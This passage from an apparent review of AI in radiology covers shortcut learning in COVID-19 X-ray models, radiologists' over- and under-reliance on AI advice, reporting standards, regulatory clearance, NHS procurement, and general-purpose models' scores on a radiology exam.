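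A Dutch team led by Keelin Murphy avoided this problem in *COVID-19 on Chest Radiographs* (2020). They adapted the tuberculosis software CAD4TB and tested it on 454 X-rays of patients with suspected COVID-19 at a single hospital. About half of the patients had the disease. The AUC was 0.81, and the software matched or outperformed six human readers at most thresholds. That AUC is much lower than those of many other COVID-19 models, but it is more believable because the infected and uninfected patients had passed through the same department in the same few weeks.

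Across the literature as a whole, the models appeared highly accurate. *Application of Artificial Intelligence for Screening COVID-19 Patients Using Digital Images*, a meta-analysis published in April 2021, pooled 16 studies and reported a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 96%.

### Why none of the models was fit for use

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021), Michael Roberts of the University of Cambridge and colleagues concluded that none of the models they examined in detail was fit for clinical use. They found 2,212 papers and preprints from January to early October 2020 and judged 415 of them relevant. They then examined in detail the 62 that described their methods well enough to pass a quality check.

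Many of the problems came from the images. Few hospitals could share large numbers of COVID-19 scans, so researchers relied on public collections that volunteers had assembled from journal articles and websites. Some collections contained other collections under a new name, so a team that combined two of them could end up testing its model on images from the training set. One popular set of pneumonia images came from children aged one to five. A model trained to distinguish these from X-rays of adults with COVID-19 could score well just by telling children from adults.

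Pooling such studies cannot correct errors they share. An average of 16 inflated results is still inflated, and its narrow confidence interval makes it look more certain.

### How a network learns the source of an image

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington showed how this happens. The network solves the training task with a clue that has nothing to do with the disease, which computer scientists call shortcut learning.

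Suppose that all the X-rays of COVID-19 come from hospital A and all the others from an older archive, B. Radiographers at A place a particular metal letter on the image to mark the patient's left or right side, and it appears in 90% of A's images but only 5% of B's. Training rewards any feature that separates the two groups, whether or not the researchers intended the network to use it. The letter is far easier to detect than faint haze in the lungs, so the network may learn to rely on the letter instead.

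The team then tests the network on images it has not seen, but these come from the same two sources, so the clue still works. The clue fails only at a new hospital, where radiographers use the same letter for everyone. The table shows how a network that relied on the letter alone would perform.

| | Held-back images from A and B | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 images with the letter | 90% | 90% |
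| Other images with the letter | 5% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.925 | 0.50 |

This network's AUC of 0.925 suggests expert performance, but the network uses no information from the lungs. A real network can combine many clues unrelated to the lungs, including brightness, text, shoulder position and how a hospital crops its images.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on public data sets put together in this way. The networks were almost perfect on held-back images from the same sources but much worse on images from elsewhere. To find out why, the team calculated which pixels had most influenced each decision. Some were in the lungs, but others were on the side markers and at the edges of the image. The team also used a second kind of network to alter X-rays until the classifier labelled them positive or negative, and this often changed the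 markers as well as the lungs.

Such maps can expose a shortcut but cannot rule one out, because a difference in brightness or contrast may affect the lung area too. A better safeguard is to collect images of sick and healthy patients from the same hospitals, machines and months. External test sets need the same matching, since one that draws the two groups from separate sources may contain the same shortcut.

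This helps to explain why the mammography systems carried over to clinical practice better than the COVID-19 models. In a screening programme, women with and without cancer are scanned on the same machines, and nobody knows at the time who has cancer. Freeman and colleagues nevertheless cite the work on COVID-19 as a warning for breast screening.

### Reporting standards and whether studies improved

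In September 2020, an international group published two sets of guidelines for clinical trials of AI. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, which researchers write before a trial, and CONSORT-AI covers the report of the results. Both extend existing standards for trials of any treatment. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should describe the skills users need, how the software fits into the clinic, how they handled its inputs and outputs, how people interacted with it, and what errors occurred. These details matter, as in the Scottish screening study, where the AI could not process about a tenth of the examinations it received, and in London, where the way it presented its findings may have affected whether readers believed them.

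The two guidelines apply only to trials, whereas most of the 2019 and 2020 papers measured accuracy on stored images. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2021) set out plans for a standard for such studies. The standard, STARD-AI, appeared in 2025. *Black box no more*, a review of rules for adopting AI in British imaging departments, lists CLAIM, a checklist for studies of AI in medical imaging, and DECIDE-AI, which covers the early tests between the laboratory and a large trial.

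Checklists work only if journals enforce them, as *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* points out. They also improve how studies are described more directly than how they are designed. A COVID-19 model whose sick patients were adults and whose healthy ones were toddlers would still be useless if the team reported every detail, though readers would be able to see why.

The evidence on reporting so far is discouraging. Yoon and colleagues scored their 16 mammography studies against CLAIM, and the average study reported 25 of the 42 items. Fewer than a third described the model in detail, or explained how the researchers had trained it or chosen the final version. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence*, a 2025 review of 27 studies of eye images, found that most fell short of the same checklist. Many of the studies in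 both reviews appeared before the checklist or soon after it, so these results are weak evidence of its effect.

Study designs have improved more clearly, at least in breast screening. Freeman and colleagues found no prospective study in May 2021. Since then, researchers have published the randomised Swedish trial and prospective studies from Stockholm, Germany and Scotland, and Britain's EDITH trial is recruiting. Chest imaging also has randomised trials, but much of the evidence on commercial products remains weak, as the 2024 review of lung CT software found.

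## How radiologists act on an AI's answer

In most hospitals that use AI, a radiologist sees the software's output and then decides. The pair can do better than either alone only if the radiologist follows the AI when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI each read the same 100 X-rays and get 80 right, with unrelated errors. On average, both are right on 64 images, only the AI on 16, only the radiologist on 16, and neither on 4. The radiologist's accuracy with the AI's help depends on how they handle the 32 disagreements.

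| How the radiologist responds | Correct AI advice accepted, of 16 | Wrong AI advice accepted, of 16 | Right answers, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Always follows the AI | 16 | 16 | 80 |
| Follows it half the time, right or wrong | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| Follows it mostly when it is right | 12 | 4 | 88 |
| Always picks the right answer | 16 | 0 | 96 |

If a radiologist and an AI each get 80 cases right, the radiologist does not improve simply by following the AI more often. If the AI gets 90 right, a radiologist who follows it in a random half of their disagreements gets about 85 right. With the AI's help, the American radiologists in Google's 2024 study of lung CT likewise did better than on their own but worse than the AI alone.

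### Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities

A team led by the MIT economist Nikhil Agarwal measured how radiologists weigh an AI's opinion against their own. The work first circulated as a 2023 working paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues). The figures here come from their August 2026 revision.

The team recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read images remotely for hospitals, and gave them chest X-rays of 324 patients from Stanford. For each image, the radiologists estimated the probability of various findings and decided whether the patient needed follow-up. They saw the X-ray either alone or with the patient's history, the AI's predictions, or both. The AI, a Stanford research system called CheXpert, gave a probability for each finding and had no access to the history. Before starting, the radiologists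 studied 50 examples of its output. Five chest specialists who could see the patients' histories set the reference standard, so "accuracy" here means agreement with their average opinion.

The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' estimates raised the AUC to 0.88. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to them, but on average their accuracy did not improve and they took 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history reduced their error by 4%.

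Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it confidently predicted that a finding was absent, and worse when it gave an intermediate probability. They also did worse with it on cases where they had been highly confident that a finding was absent when reading without it.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people revise a probability. It works with odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

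new odds = (own odds)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

Someone who used all the information correctly would have b = d = 1. The fitted values for the radiologists were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. On its own, it would waste part of the AI's benefit but never make a radiologist's decisions worse.

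The harm came from a second error. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray. Suppose that 10% of patients have a finding, and that for one patient the radiologist estimates a probability of 40% and the AI estimates 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence becomes more suspicious. The strength of the AI's evidence is (0.3 ÷ 0.7) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.9), or 3.86, and the formula raises the radiologist's estimate from 40% to about 50%. But the AI gave a lower probability than the radiologist from the same X-ray, so the estimate should probably have gone down.

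The team sorted the readings by the effect this second error should have on them, then checked the actual effect. The last column shows the change in the average gap between the radiologist's probability and the reference standard. The average gap was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Predicted effect of seeing the AI's output | Share of readings | Observed change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 25.1% | −0.095 |
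| Could go either way | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Worse | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to almost exactly zero.

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and a price of $10 for a radiologist's reading. For airspace opacity, the AI alone should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a missed finding costs far more, a radiologist should be involved in about half of the cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. They concluded that radiologists should work mainly "next to as opposed to with AI". If radiologists learned to weigh the AI's predictions properly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI help.

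This last step is the most speculative. The calculation deals with one finding at a time. If the AI determines whether there is airspace opacity, someone still has to look for fractures and nodules, so it may save little time. The AI also gave only probabilities, whereas many commercial products mark the suspicious area on the image.

### Who gains from AI help

AI might help some radiologists a good deal even if it brings no average gain. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for such radiologists among 140 of the participants in the same experiment, across 15 findings. On an error scale from 0 to 100, the effect of AI help ranged from raising a radiologist's error by 1.3 points to lowering it by 1.4. The radiologists' errors without AI ranged from 6.1 to 14.2, so the effect could noticeably change a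 radiologist's standing among colleagues. On the basic question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effect ranged much more widely, from raising error by 8.9 points to lowering it by 5.6.

Years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain from the AI. Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more than stronger ones either. Yu and colleagues point out that it is easy to find such a pattern by mistake, because a radiologist who has a bad day without the AI will look unskilled and will probably do better the next time, with or without help. Weaker readers seemed to gain more when the team measured skill and improvement on the same cases, but the pattern was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for each.

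The AI's errors mattered more. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference standard, radiologists improved by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, they got worse by 16.8, though this happened in only 371 readings. Overestimates also did more harm than underestimates of the same size.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) qualifies the finding on skill by analysing all 227 radiologists and adding a measure of how well they judged their own accuracy. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time and on average 90% confident is well calibrated. Among radiologists with similar calibration, the less accurate ones gained more from AI, and among those with similar accuracy, the better calibrated ones gained more. This makes sense because people who know when they are likely to be wrong also know when to take advice. The effects are small, though.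 Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better improved by about half a percentage point more. The link with calibration was also not statistically significant in some of Martin's checks, including one that gave every radiologist equal weight.

### Following the AI when it is wrong

Automation bias is the opposite error to automation neglect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it by asking 27 radiologists to give BI-RADS scores to 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

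| Radiologists | Correct scores when the suggestion was right | Correct scores when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists did best but still gave the wrong score more than half of the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily persuaded to score too high. When the suggestion was right, all three groups still gave a wrong score about one time in five, so the same radiologists trusted the AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

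The experiment's design partly explains the size of the fall. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got right without one, and some may have been hard cases. A BI-RADS score that is off by one step may not change the woman's care. A real product would also probably not be wrong on 30% of cases right after a perfect start.

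An experiment with brain scans did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the wall of an artery, with and without software that raised false alarms on some scans. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false alarms normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software but 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced ones it stayed at 19. With three readers at each level, the result is only suggestive, but it fits the mammography experiment's finding that experience protects against bad advice. This is compatible with Yu's finding that experience does not predict who gains from AI, since experienced readers may also reject more of the good advice.

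An AI can also mislead radiologists when it misses a cancer. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten NHS screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience to read 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with Lunit's commercial software. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software. Eye tracking showed that their gaze paused slightly less often on these cases with the software (0.44 fixations per second against 0.47).

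Readers' specificity unexpectedly rose from 21% to 39% with the AI on the 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had falsely marked. The software displayed a score from 0 to 100 with each mark, and many of these marks may have had low scores, which could reassure a reader who was already suspicious of the area. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one example in which the highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on that mammogram when they read it alone, and two did so with the software. However, readers took longer when there were more marks, spending 25 seconds on mammograms with none and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

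The researchers deliberately included many of the software's mistakes in the test. Nearly a quarter of the cases were cancers that it had missed, whereas a screening reader might see one or two such cases per thousand women. In the Stockholm comparison of three products, Lunit's missed 134 of 739 cancers. If readers' sensitivity for those 134 fell by 32 percentage points, they would miss about 43 more cancers, and would have to find another 7% of the cancers that the software flagged to make up the loss. That gain is plausible, but the losses can offset much of the software's benefit.

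RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports a 2025 study with a more balanced set of cases, in which 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists were more accurate overall with AI and took no longer. Eye tracking showed that they spent more time looking at the areas that contained tumours. AI directed radiologists' attention in both experiments, so its effect depends on whether it directs them to the right place.

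### Explanations, reading order and training

One proposed remedy is for the AI to explain its answer. In an experiment that RSNA reported, radiologists and other physicians received either local explanations, which highlight the part of the image behind the AI's answer, or global ones, which show similar images from earlier cases. When the AI was right, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the AI was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. On these figures, local explanations give better results overall if the AI is right in more than a quarter of cases. But they did not help physicians notice the AI's errors, and physicians who received them trusted the AI's advice more quickly whether or not it was correct.

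In another experiment, clinicians saw predictions from a model that researchers had deliberately biased. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when the predictions came without explanations and 63.9% when they came with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

Thomas Dratsch suggested in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* that software should display the probability of each output and that users should learn how it reaches that output. The radiologists in Agarwal's study had the probabilities and some training, but still combined the predictions poorly with their own judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice.

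In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's output, to prevent anchoring, in which a person fixes on the first piece of information and fails to revise their judgment. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who notices faint spikes on a lump, a sign of cancer, but drops the concern because the AI gave the lump a low score.

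The advice is sensible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Some of the radiologists behind Agarwal's estimates recorded their own opinion of each case before seeing the AI's, so reading first does not by itself teach people to weigh the two opinions correctly. Reading first also gives up one possible benefit. The Swedish trial of Transpara showed radiologists the score before the image so that a high score would make them look harder.

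The order in which radiologists read with and without AI can also distort results. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists read 50 X-rays alone and then 50 others with AI. Their average score rose from 597 to 619, and their time fell 41%, from 3,279 to 1,926 seconds. But everyone used the AI second, after 50 cases of practice. Agarwal and colleagues, who varied the order, found that familiarity with the screen made radiologists faster and that the AI made them slightly slower.

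### Losing skill

Doctors who come to depend on AI may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who had begun to use software that points out possible growths. In examinations without the software, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before they started using it and 22.4% afterwards.

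That is a fall of about a fifth, but it comes from a single before-and-after study, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. Sánchez considers the finding a signal to investigate rather than an established effect.

Radiology trials are poorly suited to detecting such a loss of skill. In the Swedish trial, the same radiologists read mammograms both with and without AI, so they kept practising unaided reading. Radiologists in a programme that uses AI for every woman do not get that practice. A loss of skill would matter most for the cancers that the software misses, because only the radiologist can find those.

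### Where the pair did better

By contrast, AI clearly helped in some randomised trials. Radiologists in the Swedish trial detected 29% more cancers with AI, and Korean radiologists who used AI on chest X-rays detected more than twice as many nodules that needed follow-up. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients in which doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

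In the colonoscopy and chest X-ray trials, the software mainly helped doctors notice things they would have overlooked, by marking a place for them to examine and judge. The radiologists in Agarwal's study instead received a number for each finding and could not tell what it was based on. AI seems to help less with tasks that depend on interpretation. In a trial Sánchez reports, physicians scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%.

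A mark that the doctor can check is not enough if most marks are false. Radiologists dismissed nearly all the marks of older computer-aided detection, and the London arbitrators rejected most of the extra cancers that Google's system flagged, along with thousands of false alarms. A false mark takes little time to dismiss during a colonoscopy, because the doctor only has to look at the spot again.

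The benefit of AI help also depends on the gap in skill between the reader and the AI, since someone much less accurate than the AI gains even by following it blindly. In the X-ray studies collected in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, AI help raised the AUC of doctors who were not radiologists by 0.13 to 0.17, far more than the 0.02 that Google's lung software added for radiologists.

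General radiologists reading mammograms may be in a similar position. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, describes a prospective study of DeepHealth's software with 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists. Axente (2026), of DeepHealth, reports in *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* that the general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, close to that of specialists using the same software. Axente describes the increase as an association, so differences other than the software may have contributed.

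The Swedish trial also relied less on each radiologist's judgement of the AI, because the AI's score determined how many people read each mammogram. This comes close to the division of work that Agarwal and colleagues recommend, although a radiologist still looked at every image. In an editorial that RSNA announced in July 2025, Agarwal's co-author Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol argued for separating the roles of AI and radiologists more clearly, because radiologists were "stuck between distrust and dependence".

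The main objection to a full separation is that nobody would catch the AI's mistakes on the images it handled alone. The Nottingham experiment weakens that objection but does not remove it. Experienced readers who could see the software's marks found 39% of the cancers it had left unmarked. That was far fewer than they found when reading alone, but more than would be found if no one looked.

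## Approval, purchase and daily use since 2020

Before a hospital can use an AI product, a regulator has to allow its sale, and the hospital has to choose it, pay for it and connect it to its computers. Regulators have cleared more than a thousand radiology products, most of them without a prospective study. Hospitals have adopted them slowly, and demand for radiologists has grown.

### What regulators require

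The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and puts most AI products in the middle one. Their makers usually apply through the 510(k) procedure, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA compares the two products' purpose, technology and test results. A new type of product can use the De Novo procedure, and the riskiest products need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Of the 1,430 AI devices authorised by the end of 2025, 1,376 went through 510(k), according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

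This procedure does not require a prospective trial. A product may be equivalent to an older one that never had a trial either, so gaps in the evidence can pass from one generation of products to the next, as Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) point out in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Software that marks suspicious areas does need a reader study, but it can be done in a laboratory.

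The FDA still reviews radiology software closely. In April 2026 it refused a petition from the Australian company Harrison.ai to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that every application the agency cleared over several years for one type of detection software had first been put on hold, partly because of faults in the performance tests or their results. Many of those applicants had already obtained clearance for a similar product. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would easily notice if a product got worse. The FDA replied that a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm on a mammogram from a false one without a biopsy.

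Clearance applies to a specific version of the software. Since 2022, American law has let makers submit a plan for future changes with their application, so that they do not need a new clearance for each planned update. Such a plan could help with the kind of drift that Google's team encountered in London, but only if the maker foresees the change.

In Europe a product needs a CE mark. Under the rules in force until May 2021, makers could certify low-risk (class I) products themselves, while those in class IIa and above needed an audit by an outside body. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that 32 of 100 radiology products were in class I, and that similar products were sometimes in different classes. The Medical Device Regulation, which replaced those rules, requires more clinical evidence and monitoring after sale. The makers'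 evidence is not public, so hospitals have to rely on published papers.

### How many clearances rest on prospective studies

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, of which about 76%, or roughly 1,230, were in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

*FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) examines the public summaries of 717 radiology devices authorised up to June 2024.

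| Type of testing in the FDA summary | Devices, of 717 |
|---|---|
| Any clinical testing | 208 (29%) |
| A human using the device | 56 (8%) |
| Prospective testing | 33 (5%) |
| All three | 6 (1%) |

The summaries may leave out some tests, and many of the devices do not compete with radiologists. The two most common FDA categories cover software that manages and processes images, and the three companies with the most clearances are the scanner makers GE HealthCare, Siemens Healthineers and Philips, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*. A program that sharpens a scan or measures an organ may not need a trial. The 5% figure is more worrying for products that detect disease, but Sivakumar and colleagues did not report a separate figure for them.

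Abulibdeh and colleagues found a much lower number, linking only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices to a registered trial. They searched for registrations by following links in the FDA's summaries, a method that would miss trials that began after clearance or that the maker did not cite. The Swedish trial of Transpara, for instance, began years after the product went on sale. Their count is therefore a better guide to the evidence the FDA had at clearance than to all the evidence now available.

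### Published evidence on products sold in Europe

Van Leeuwen and colleagues also searched for peer-reviewed papers on the 100 products they surveyed and found none for 64 of them. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the search for the 173 products on sale in March 2023. The last four rows of the table compare the 237 papers in the first survey with the 421 added by the second.

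| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products with any peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence beyond stand-alone accuracy | 18% | 31% |
| Papers using data from several centres | 30% | 41% |
| Papers independent of the maker | 49% | 45% |
| Papers using data from several countries | 15% | 11% |
| Papers with a prospective design | 19% | 16% |

The share of products with a paper rose most among those that stayed on the market. Of the 85 products in both surveys, 39% had a paper in 2020 and 81% in 2023. The quality of the papers barely changed, with slight falls in the shares of independent and prospective studies that could be due to chance.

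The second row of the table also covers a wider range of studies than it appears to. It includes any study of how the software affects radiologists' readings, including laboratory reader studies like those of 2019 and 2020, as well as studies of treatment, patients' health and costs. Antonissen and colleagues stopped searching before the Swedish trial and the German study of Vara's software appeared, but they note that large prospective studies like these remain concentrated in breast imaging.

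The number of new products entering the European market fell from 44 in 2020 to 24 in 2021 and 4 in 2022. Antonissen and colleagues attribute this to the new regulation and to investors losing interest. By contrast, the FDA authorised 221 AI devices of all kinds in 2023. A register on the research platform Grand Challenge now lists 244 CE-marked radiology products, so the European market has grown again since the survey.

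### Buying chest-imaging AI for the NHS

Surveys suggest that AI use among radiologists has grown. About 30% of respondents to an American College of Radiology survey in 2020 used AI. In European Society of Radiology surveys, the share rose from 20% in 2018 to 48% in 2024. Radiologists interested in AI are probably more likely to reply, and "using AI" can mean using one program on one type of scan.

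The evidence from England is better because outside researchers followed a national programme from the start. In July 2023, NHS England launched a £21 million fund to bring chest X-ray and CT software to 66 of its 124 acute hospital trusts, grouped into 12 regional networks. For *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff and suppliers and sat in on meetings in ten of the networks.

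The programme had planned to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the software in December. In the three networks the team studied most closely, contracts were signed between March and September 2024. The software was running in 24 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025, 18 months after the planned start.

Most of the causes of delay lay in procurement and installation, not in the accuracy of the software. Each network had to set up a panel of clinicians, IT staff and procurement specialists, and some members doubted that they knew enough about AI to compare the bids. Losing bidders challenged the decisions, sometimes through lawyers. The networks could choose a product but could not sign contracts for their hospitals. Each hospital had its own image archive, so engineers often had to repeat the work of connecting the software. Each also had its own safety forms and committees,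 and some committees rarely met. Clinicians did much of this work on top of their normal duties. Hospitals with a dedicated project manager moved faster.

The second phase of the evaluation, summarised in Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), studied the software in use. Where the team could measure it, the AI had moved about 90% of the X-rays with a high suspicion of cancer to the front of the queue. The effects on patients were inconsistent. Some trusts followed up more people and others fewer, and results were better where CT scanners had spare capacity. Costs fell slightly, but the estimated gain in patients' health was negligible. Many trusts lacked the data to monitor the software's effects, and one had to stop using its product when the supplier went bankrupt.

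In June 2026 the British government announced £20 million to extend the software to every trust in England by 2029. In its announcement, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, it said the tools had given more than 4 million people a faster diagnosis or all-clear. It also said radiologists now analyse scans in an average of 4 days, "compared to 8 days for the most complex cases previously". The two figures may not be comparable, since complex cases would naturally take longer than the average scan. Three months earlier, the randomised trial by Woznitza and colleagues had found that moving suspicious X-rays up the queue did not bring forward lung cancer diagnoses. The software may still help as a second reader, but the NHS programme has not yet measured whether it finds more cancers.

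### Payment and liability

American hospitals have an extra reason to hesitate, because insurers often pay nothing for an AI reading. In December 2026, however, Yesil reported in *FDA Clears AI Chest Scan Screening Tools* that hospitals could bill Medicare for two newly cleared Qure.ai programs that look for lung nodules and coronary artery calcium on existing chest CT scans. Yesil considers the lack of payment the main obstacle to such tools.

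Payment can speed up adoption without improving care, as happened when Medicare paid for computer-aided detection. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that the same incentive persists because insurers that pay for cleared devices do not ask for evidence that patients benefit.

Responsibility for mistakes is less settled. Senior clinicians in the NHS programme asked who would be accountable if a reader and the software both missed a disease, but the training did not cover this. In an American experiment published in 2025, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if an AI had flagged it. A radiologist who expects to be judged this way has a reason to accept doubtful AI alerts, which would lead to more unnecessary tests.

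### Hinton's forecast and the demand for radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, the shortage of radiologists is worse. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American residency programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology posts that year, and that radiologists' average income had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated in its census for 2024 that Britain had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that his 2016 remark had been too broad and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

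One explanation is that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. They also advise other doctors, choose and supervise scans, perform procedures and talk to patients. Most AI products detect one or a few conditions, so a radiologist who uses them still has to look at the rest of the image. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans.

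The other explanation is that rules and payment hold back systems that are ready. The strongest evidence for this comes from breast screening. In the Swedish trial, screening with AI found more cancers with far fewer readings, yet NHS rules still required two human readers when Google's system ran in London. Hospitals also repeat checks that others have already made, as the English programme showed.

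In screening mammography, prospective studies already support replacing many second readings with AI, and regulation is a large part of the remaining obstacle. In general radiology, the obstacles are more often in the software. The four products that Plesner's team tested on Danish hospital patients raised far more false alarms than radiologists did, and loosening regulation would not have fixed that. Mammography is also too small a share of radiologists' work for savings there to reverse a national shortage.

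### Reading without a radiologist

A few products are allowed to issue a result that no radiologist has checked. They include the tuberculosis software that WHO accepts in place of a human reader. The others handle images that look normal.

Oxipit's ChestLink, one of 14 higher-risk (class IIb) products listed in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, received a European certificate in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays on its own. When Plesner's team tested it on Danish patients, it left 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays for a radiologist. It cleared only 28% of the normal ones, or 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study. A threshold strict enough to be safe saved little work among these hospital patients, most of whom had abnormal X-rays.

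Screening is more promising, because nearly everyone screened is healthy. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), Vara obtained a certificate in September 2026 that lets its software report normal mammograms in 32 European countries without direct review by a radiologist. Nobody yet knows how many cancers a programme would miss if no one read these mammograms, because radiologists in the German study read them all. The certificate permits sale and use but does not oblige national programmes to drop their own rules on double reading.

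In the NHS chest programme, a person made every clinical decision. In most networks, readers were supposed to finish their own assessment before opening the AI's result. Staff and patients told the evaluators that autonomous reading by AI would need strong monitoring, which many of the trusts were not equipped to provide.

### General-purpose models

The systems of 2019 and 2020 each learned a narrow task from labelled scans. Since 2023, general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini have been able to interpret images, and anyone can ask them about an X-ray. *Radiology's Last Exam*, published by researchers in India in September 2025, is a test of 50 difficult diagnoses. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on the same test. Models released since then may have narrowed or closed the gap with qualified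 radiologists.

This test has some of the same weaknesses as the earlier studies. With 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 51% runs from about 37% to 65%, so Gemini's lead over the trainees could be due to chance. The researchers chose cases for their difficulty, as in the enriched reader studies. Because every case had something to diagnose, the test could not measure how often a model would find disease in a healthy person. It also left out the earlier scans and the rest of the patient's record, which radiologists use at work. A high score on such a test would be good evidence of knowledge but only weak evidence that a model could read scans safely in daily practice.

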